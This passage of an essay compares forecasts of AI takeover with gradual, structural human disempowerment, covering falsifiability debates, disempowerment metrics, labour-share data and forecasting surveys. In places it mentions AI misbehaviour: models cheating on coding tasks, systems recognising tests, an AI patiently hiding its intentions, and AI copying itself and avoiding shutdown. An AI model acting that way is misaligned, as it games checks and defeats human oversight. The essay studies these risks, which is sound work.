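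In the example, the 90% has to cover futures in which AI progress stalls, people govern AI well, or a takeover ends several calm decades, as well as futures that nobody has imagined. If the right figure were 70%, the stable decade would lower her estimate only to 27%. If it were 60%, her estimate would not change.

"Structural risk" can add a second catch-all to the calculation. If it means every AI catastrophe without a culprit, updating on an observation requires estimating how likely that observation would be under diffuse disasters that no one has described. Comparing two specific stories avoids both catch-alls, because under Bayes' rule the new odds between the stories are just the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The result shows only which story has become more likely relative to the other, not how probable either is.

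### The same charge against takeover stories

Takeover stories have attracted this criticism too. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attack the case Yudkowsky and Soares make in their book. They argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems, and none that anyone can test on earlier ones. The three have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

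Barnett and colleagues mainly criticise the suggestion that friendly behaviour from today's AI proves little because developers trained the systems to sound friendly. They offer the analogy of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, and a poisoner would also want to look generous. But without specific evidence of a plot, nobody should believe in one.

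A generous colleague and a careful poisoner are about equally likely to bring cookies, so the cookies don't change the odds that a colleague is a poisoner. People eat them because poisoners are rare. The comparison with AI therefore depends on the starting probability that a superintelligent system is hostile, which nobody can estimate by counting past cases. Yudkowsky and Soares think their theory justifies a high starting probability, while Barnett and colleagues think the theory is weak and the probability should be low. Evidence that chatbots are friendly can't settle this disagreement if both sides expect them to be.

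S.K., a forum user, answered the essay line by line in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*. S.K. points out that no known model could survive without people or take control from them, so a system with hostile goals would gain nothing from rebelling yet. S.K. adds that leading systems probably know when people are testing them. This is a fair explanation of why the absence of rebellion is weak evidence against the theory. But it also supports much of the complaint, because it means that good behaviour from today's systems is weak evidence either way.

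Bad behaviour by AI systems did not settle the matter either. Yudkowsky and Soares listed six kinds of incident as signs that these systems have alien drives, including models that cheated on coding tasks and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues replied that all of these behaviours are distinctly human. S.K. countered with the fascination with spirals that one version of ChatGPT developed, which is harder to find in people. There was no list beforehand of what would count as alien, so each side could fit the incidents to its own theory.

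The essay dates from November 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face, but both sides can also explain the attack. Barnett and colleagues expect a long intermediate period in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but not others, so that people notice problems and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that corrections that work on weak systems may fail on the first one strong enough to win. The two views differ over whether incidents become rarer and milder as systems grow more capable. If they do, that favours Barnett and colleagues, though an AI that was patiently hiding its intentions would produce the same record for a while.

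An older forum essay, *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, complained that whenever critics rule out one route to disaster, "a new one will pop up". Someone replied that Carlsmith had set out the argument as a list of premises leading to a conclusion. That is a good partial answer, because critics can attack each premise separately and events can bear on each one, as they have on the premise that people would be able to build such systems.

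The two kinds of risk still differ in how easily they could be confirmed. A takeover would be hard to miss, so if one happened, it would clearly confirm the prediction, even if too late to be of any use. Gradual disempowerment might not happen at any clear moment, so two historians in 2100 with the same records could disagree about whether it had happened.

### How much loss counts as disempowerment

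The historians might disagree because they differ on what counts as disempowerment. A discussion under *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* shows how hard the word is to define. One commenter asked whether the people in Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, who live well but have no actual power over the machine Minds, are empowered, pets, or both. The same commenter asked whether society empowers the typical person today. If it doesn't, a forecaster who predicts disempowerment is predicting something that has already happened.

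*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a stricter definition than most. People must lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. Dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control does not qualify. The paper represents influence on a scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (a strong say), but accepts that someone must still judge which forms of influence matter and whose interests they represent.

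Forecasts of "human disempowerment" depend heavily on whose influence counts. Suppose that in 2080 a thousand people own all the important AI systems and direct them as they wish, while everyone else lives on an allowance. Davidson would call this concentrated power, but most of the other eight or ten billion people would probably say they had lost their influence. Two forecasters could agree on every detail of that future, and on how likely it is, and still give very different probabilities for disempowerment.

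The requirement that the loss be permanent is also hard to test, because nobody can observe permanence on any particular date. *Policy myopia* suggests looking for a "reversibility threshold", a point after which ordinary institutions could no longer rebuild the human skills they had lost. The paper does not say where that point lies for any real system and leaves the question to research. Even so, the threshold replaces a claim about the whole future with one that people can test, about whether institutions can still rebuild those skills.

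Writing for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) go further towards a measurement in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They note that there are no widely accepted metrics for the loss of human decision-making, and propose three taken from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter when they agree. The metrics describe how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small they can be, and who belongs to the smallest ones.

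A committee of five that decides by majority shows how this works. Any three members can carry a vote, so there are ten smallest decisive coalitions. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten is all human, but the three humans can still win any vote if they vote together. If AI takes a third seat, no all-human coalition can win, and the three AI members can decide everything. Each replacement changes the makeup of the smallest decisive coalitions but not their size, which stays at three, and the third replacement matters far more than the first.

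Most real influence is harder to count than votes. Moon and Boudreaux recognise that AI could also weaken people by choosing which options reach them. A committee of five humans might look healthy while approving whatever a machine had shortlisted. Moon and Boudreaux's model also has a formal end state, in which a single smallest coalition can decide every question. That end state would describe a human junta as well as rule by machines, so an observer would still have to check who was in the coalition.

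### Preconditions and indicators

The argument for gradual disempowerment depends on several developments, each of which could fail to happen. The table lists some of them, each with an illustrative indicator and a result that would count against the theory.

| What the theory needs | Possible indicator | Result that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI can do most work without people | Share of work that AI agents can take over completely | The share levels off although AI keeps improving |
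| Workers lose their economic position | Labour's share of income | The share recovers while companies use more AI |
| States neglect people they no longer need | Wage taxes as a share of revenue, compared with public services | Wage taxes shrink but services and elections stay as good |
| Human oversight becomes a formality | Share of planted errors that officials catch | The share stays high as officials rely more on AI |
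| People can't reverse the change | Drills in which staff work without AI | Staff take the work back without much difficulty |

Some of these already have measurements. For the first, *The Delegation Divide* (2026) estimates how much work people could hand to AI agents in 433 kinds of occupation, weighted by employment in 146 countries. Worldwide, agents could take over 35.2% of the work at least partly, but only 2.5% of it fully. The index also records four kinds of barrier to further delegation: physical limits, accountability, trust and access. These figures describe what people could delegate, not what they have delegated. They suggest that the theory's starting condition was still far off in October 2026. The 2.5% is the most important figure to track in later editions, because people who still do part of a job have some bargaining power.

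Labour's share of income, the portion of output paid to workers, has fallen, as the theory predicts. According to Fortune (2026), the American share fell to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since official records began in 1947. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* reports 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026. FRED's *Business Sector* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows that the share fell by about another 0.7% in the third quarter, an annual rate of 2.9%.

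These records are weak evidence that gradual disempowerment is coming. The share has fallen about eleven points from 63.9% in early 2000, and about ten of those points had been lost by the third quarter of 2025. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) attributes a decline of about 19% over six decades first to globalisation and automation and later to the rise of a few dominant companies. Another record low was therefore likely whether or not AI is going to disempower anyone. If a new low was 80% likely with gradual disempowerment coming and 70% likely without it, seeing one should raise a 30% estimate of gradual disempowerment only to 33%.

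A recovery in labour's share would be much more informative than the expected decline, which confirms little. Suppose the share returned to its level in 2000 while companies used ever more AI, and suppose this had a 2% chance of happening if the theory is true and an 8% chance if it is false. Someone who had given the theory a 30% chance of being true would then lower that to about 10%. A decline could also mean that power is passing to shareholders, as Davidson would expect, and not to machines.

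The dependence of states on taxing workers has a similar weakness. A government that taxed AI companies heavily and shared out the money would depend less on workers by design, and its citizens might be better off. The theory predicts that such a government would eventually neglect them. The first countries where wage taxes shrink because of AI will test this prediction. If public services and fair elections hold up there for a decade or more, then institutions had reasons to treat people well other than needing them.

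*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is a large study of AI's effects on individual users. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and one of their two co-authors, Douglas, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that might lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

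Among conversations on which users had sent feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and a change in who sends feedback could explain it. They also found that users gave such conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. One step in the argument, which Davidson had found unlikely, is that companies stop offering truthful AI because customers prefer flattery. The ratings give some support to the claim about customers, but they don't yet show whether companies would give in to that preference.

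The low rate of severe cases, by contrast, is little evidence for or against gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if every system served its user well. Sharma and colleagues distinguish their subject from the more permanent and structural loss in that theory.

Decisions that officials leave to AI can be counted, but the count is hard to interpret. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that figures for AI use don't distinguish uses that strengthen people from uses that weaken them. A programmer who lets AI write all her code, for example, may have more control over what she builds. Davidson goes further. He thinks refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. A rising number of unreviewed decisions would worry him only if the systems making them were untrustworthy.

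The same post proposes a better test, which is to send human overseers some cases they should reject and see whether they do. Suppose officials who check an AI system's benefit decisions catch 90 of 100 planted errors this year and 40 of 100 three years later. Humans would still legally make each decision, but they would have become a rubber stamp. A commenter warned that the test would miss failures with institutional causes. An official may spot an error and say nothing because admitting it would make the agency liable, or the agency may respond too slowly to matter.

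Experiments could also test whether people can take the work back. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) predicts that returning to a task becomes disproportionately harder the more of it someone has delegated, whereas ordinary theories of forgetting predict a steady decline. To decide between these predictions, the paper proposes following matched groups who work with and without AI, and periodically having everyone do the task unaided. If performance fell in a straight line, the paper's central claim would be wrong. A steady loss of skill could still eventually leave people dependent on AI, but they could measure the loss and estimate how long they had left to reverse it.

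## How to compare the two kinds of risk on equal terms

Many of the distortions in comparing takeover with structural risk come from setting a detailed story beside a vague one, or a century beside a decade. Whoever writes the questions can remove such differences before anyone answers. Five rules would do much of the work:

1. Describe both risks in the same amount of detail.
2. Put each future in exactly one category, and decide in advance where mixed cases go.
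3. Use one deadline and one threshold of severity.
4. Ask for each risk both as a single total and as a list of cases to add up, and publish the gap.
5. Ask what would happen if nobody acted, and separately what will probably happen.

The large AI surveys each follow some of these rules and break others, so they partly test how much the rules matter.

### What a death count leaves out

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They discussed their forecasts in teams, and the institute rewarded accuracy and persuasive reasoning. For events too distant to score, it rewarded participants for predicting the other participants' forecasts.

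The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. According to a summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute, the median estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts.

These figures are of little use for estimating structural risk, because they exclude any loss of control that is slow or kills no one. Even a decline that killed half of humanity over fifty years would not count if the deaths came at a steady pace, since fewer than a tenth of the people alive would die in any five-year period. The definition also excludes a takeover in which AI leaves most people alive.

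The institute had a practical reason to count deaths, since a count is easy to check. In a later project it wanted to include an "unrecoverable dystopia" but could not find satisfactory criteria for whether one had happened. It settled on extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world output below $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people alive. One reader objected that this covered only about a quarter of the catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. He thought AI systems that seized power would probably expand the economy and keep some people alive.

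The answer format can affect estimates even more than the definition does. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When it asked for odds instead and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median fell to less than one in ten million. If a survey asked about takeover in one format and structural risk in the other, the two estimates would not be comparable.

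### Whether later studies asked about slow disempowerment

The later project, in April and May 2023, brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports how the gap between the two groups changed with the question.

| Outcome | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
| --- | --- | --- |
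| Extinction or collapse by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| More than 60% of humanity dies within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Any of several severe outcomes in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's estimate was about 167 times the sceptics' on the first question. On the second, which kept the same deadline but lowered the threshold, it was about 32 times the sceptics'. The two groups nearly agreed on the last question, whose outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population and very low human well-being. But that question changed both the deadline and the outcomes, so it is unclear which change closed the rest of the gap.

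Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. This was their closest question to gradual disempowerment, and the median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. However, the question covers a sudden seizure of power as well as a slow transfer, and even a future in which people willingly defer to good AI advisers. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* concedes that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are bad.

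The choice of outcome also affects which evidence seems relevant. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two groups closer together. The best candidate was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would remove about 5% of the disagreement for a typical pair, whereas learning about short-term economic growth would remove almost none. If the outcome had been a gradual loss of influence, economic evidence might have ranked much higher, because that scenario begins with firms needing fewer workers.

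The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its survey of May and June 2026, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), again defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress until 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. Anyone comparing takeover with structural risk should therefore assume the same speed of progress for both.

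The closest structural question in that survey was whether two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. The median expert put the chance at roughly 25% if AI progress is rapid. Such a shift would be a serious harm, but people would still hold power, and later generations might restore democracy.

None of the results that the institute highlighted from this survey, or from the ones before and after it, concerns a slow, permanent loss of human influence. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 58.3% of experts expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions, but people could gain that skill even if their decisions no longer had any effect. The next survey, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was about AI's benefits.

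### Asking about the outcome before the route

The reader who objected to the definition of collapse also suggested a better test: whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to. The institute called this a helpful direction. The test measures power rather than deaths, so it applies equally to a seizure of power and a slow transfer.

A survey could first ask for the chance that people will have permanently lost control to AI by 2100. Respondents would then divide that probability between futures in which AI systems seized power through identifiable acts and futures in which they did not. Both risks would have the same deadline and severity, and no future could be counted under both.

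The survey needs a rule for cases that involve both kinds of risk. If a race between companies leads to a seizure of power, for example, the survey could count it as a takeover and have respondents estimate what share of takeovers would not have happened without a race. Respondents would disagree about that share, but nobody could change the total for either kind of risk by classifying the mixed cases differently.

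This design leaves out structural catastrophes in which people stay in control, such as a nuclear war that AI made more likely. Those would need a separate question with its own measure of harm, because it is hard to compare a war that kills a billion people with a peaceful, permanent loss of human influence. People who agree about the probabilities may still disagree about which is worse.

### Twenty-four risks on one scale

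*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares 24 AI risks using a common deadline and scale. For the study, 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from each risk would be between late 2025 and late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers.

The experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations keep doing what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for five of the risks.

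| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Forecasters prone to sleepwalk bias leave out how people would respond to a danger, and the table suggests how much that could matter. Misaligned AI and competitive dynamics look equally dangerous under business as usual, but mitigation reduces the risk from competitive dynamics by more than half. The experts did not think that structural risks in general are easier to fix, however. The risk from power centralisation, which is also structural, falls by only about two fifths, less than the risk from misaligned AI. One expert explained that the companies developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

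Neither column is a forecast of what will happen. Someone who thinks the mitigations have an even chance of being adopted should put the risk from competitive dynamics at about 12%, midway between the two figures. The study deliberately left the mitigations vague, so experts may have imagined different policies.

The categories also overlap. The study defines competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, and one of those systems could be misaligned. Dangerous capabilities include abilities that a misaligned system might use. Adding the probabilities would therefore count some catastrophes two or three times.

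The common scale also groups together harms of very different sizes. The study counted harm as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a civilisation-scale loss such as authoritarian lock-in. A hundred billion dollars is roughly a thousandth of the world's yearly output, while a permanent dictatorship could affect everyone. The study acknowledges this problem and suggests that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

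One of the 24 risks, "loss of human agency and autonomy", is close to gradual disempowerment. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, defines it as handing key decisions to AI in ways that could leave people disempowered. This risk was not among the five most severe. But a five-year deadline suits a cyberattack much better than a process that might take decades, so using the same deadline for every risk can still favour some of them.

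### An adjustment in each direction

Suppose a policy adviser thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will ever cause a structural catastrophe and a 6% chance of an AI takeover by 2100. The structural catastrophe looks more than three times as likely. To compare the two fairly, she narrows the first estimate to the same deadline and outcome as the second.

| What the estimate covers | Share that remains | Estimate |
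| --- | --- | --- |
| A structural catastrophe at any time | | 20% |
| Only those that happen by 2100 | 50% | 10% |
| Only those in which people permanently lose control | 40% | 4% |
| Only those she has not already counted as takeover | 75% | 3% |

Takeover now looks twice as likely as structural risk, though her beliefs have not changed. Of the 17 percentage points removed from her structural estimate, ten were for catastrophes after 2100, six were for disasters such as wars that leave people in charge, and one was already part of her takeover estimate. A government planning for the next century may care about the wars as much as about a loss of control. If so, it should put them back in the structural estimate and also widen the takeover estimate to include failed attempts that kill many people.

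The result is sensitive to her answers. If each share were ten percentage points higher, the final figure would be 5.1% instead of 3%, close to her 6% for takeover. Splitting an estimate into steps can also push it down, as critics said of Carlsmith's list. She should therefore also answer the narrow question directly, and treat a large difference between the two answers as a sign that she is unsure.

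Now suppose someone's takeover question was too broad. He gives a 10% chance that "AI takes control from humanity" by 2100, and 2% to any other permanent loss of human control. He then reviews the futures behind the 10% and finds that those making up four of the ten percentage points involve no AI system seizing control. In them, companies and governments hand over one decision after another until they cannot take them back. Moving those four points to structural risk puts both risks at 6%. The total is still 12%, but he no longer rates takeover as five times as likely as structural risk.

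Either correction could apply to a real survey, depending on its wording. The 2023 survey of AI researchers, for example, did not distinguish a seizure of power from a slow transfer, so we can't tell how much probability respondents gave to each.

### Totals and lists

A survey can measure the effect of unpacking by giving some people a single description of each risk and others a list of the cases it covers. If structural risk gets 5% from the single description and 9% when the estimates for the listed cases are added up, while takeover gets 6% and 7%, the two ranges overlap and the survey doesn't establish which risk is larger.

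The Persuasion Tournament allows a rough check of this kind, though not for structural risk. The superforecasters' median estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural events other than disease add up to about 0.47%. Their median for extinction from any cause, which the institute asked about separately, was 1%, about twice that sum. Unpacking experiments usually find the opposite, with the listed cases adding up to more than the total.

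Superforecasters may reasonably have allowed for causes that nobody had listed. But the medians of several questions need not add up to the median of their total, even if each person's answers are coherent. Researchers should first calculate the gap between each person's total and the sum of their listed causes, then take the median of those gaps. The institute did something similar in 2026 when it calculated what share of all catastrophic risk each expert attributed to AI. The median share was 67% if AI progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

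### Pathway models

Analysts can draw the steps that lead to a catastrophe instead of asking how likely it feels. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes six risks in the same format, from a hazard (the potential source of harm) to an event and its consequences. The six include both a sudden and a gradual loss of control.

| | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
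| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard | Superintelligent AI | AI with general abilities |
| Event | It makes bioweapons and builds drones | AI displaces human labour |
| Consequence | Human extinction | People lose their autonomy |

The shared format requires the gradual story to include definite steps, which answers some of the complaints about its vagueness. It also shows where people could intervene. Chin thinks measures against a sudden loss of control belong mostly before anyone builds a superintelligent system. A gradual loss starts with useful AI that people want, so most of the measures against it have to come later, such as making sure people who lose their jobs can still meet their basic needs.

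Two scenarios can share a format and still differ in content. Chin's sudden path ends in extinction and his gradual path in lost autonomy, so a reader who compares them is also comparing two levels of harm. His historical parallels also differ in how long the harm lasted. For the sudden path he uses Chile's military coup of 1973, which led to 17 years of dictatorship. For the gradual path he uses the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped erase almost $1 trillion from American share prices. Firms had taken years to automate their trading, but prices recovered in under half an hour, so the crash is a poor guide to a permanent loss.

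Each model also shows only one scenario, and Chin assigns no probabilities. An analyst could add them, but the resulting estimate would cover only that scenario and have the usual weaknesses of multi-step estimates. The models are more useful for locating disagreements. Two people who differ about gradual disempowerment can identify which arrow they disagree on, perhaps the one from lost jobs to lost political influence, and look for evidence about that step.

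### Whether people can correct their own judgement

Better questions will not remove every bias, so some researchers have looked for ways to improve the people who answer. Davies and Roy-Stang (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, review biases that might affect decisions about AI and suggest remedies for them:

- Think of more possibilities than the ones that first come to mind.
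- Show probabilities as graphs, or let people draw samples from them.
- Give each reader the same list in a different random order.
- Remind people to consider whether information is accurate.

Some of these remedies have experimental support. Graphs reduced people's neglect of base rates in one study, and drawing samples improved their probability judgements in another. But these experiments weren't about AI, and Davies and Roy-Stang propose new studies to test whether the biases affect views of AI as expected. The first remedy could make a comparison worse if a team applied it to only one risk.

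Psychology's replication problems are another reason for caution. In 2018 the AI researcher Andrew Critch drafted a list of biases that he thought had replicated well and were relevant to AI. One was the illusion of control, which a review of 53 experiments supported. It might lead people to underestimate gradual disempowerment, because they overrate their influence over what happens to them. Another was insensitivity to the scale of a harm. People may react to a million deaths much as they would to a billion, which is a reason to set an explicit severity threshold. Critch noted that this insensitivity can make estimates too high as well as too low. He did not test either bias on a comparison of takeover with structural risk.

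Discussion has done little to narrow the disagreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of argument in the tournament barely changed either side's views, despite rewards for persuading others. In the smaller project that followed, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the subject and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but their risk estimates still differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

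Tools have a better record on ordinary forecasts. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) cites work by Schoenegger and colleagues in which language-model assistants made human forecasters 23% more accurate without making their forecasts more alike. But this does not show that an assistant would improve a forecast about 2100 or correct a preference for vivid stories.

A survey also cannot solve the problem by choosing people with good forecasting records. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the tournament's participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across the 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. A low estimate of AI risk therefore does not deserve extra trust just because a superforecaster made it, but the short-term results also do not show that the experts'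 higher estimates are right.

### Risks that resist numbers

Some people doubt that structural risks can have meaningful probabilities. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that forecasters have shown their skill on tightly constrained questions, such as whether a defined event will happen by a certain date. "Will institutions stop serving people?" has no defined event or date. Rewriting it as a question about wages or elections would make it easier to score, but a society might keep both even as its institutions stopped serving people.

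This is a good reason to distrust precise figures. It applies to takeover as well, where the superforecasters' 2.13% implies far more precision than anyone has. But funders still have to choose between the risks without precise numbers, because supporting research on one leaves less money for the other.

Choosing between the two risks may not require a probability for each. When the tournament's superforecasters divided an imaginary extra $10,000 among several dangers, they gave the largest share to AI, although they thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. They may have thought the money would do more good if spent on AI risk.

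Suppose a funder is choosing between two programmes that cost the same. One would cut the risk of takeover by a twentieth, and the other would cut the risk of gradual disempowerment by a tenth. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the takeover programme is better only if takeover is more than twice as likely as gradual disempowerment. A funder who cannot put a number on either risk may still have a view about whether it is. If she has none, she has no grounds for saying that either programme would prevent more harm.
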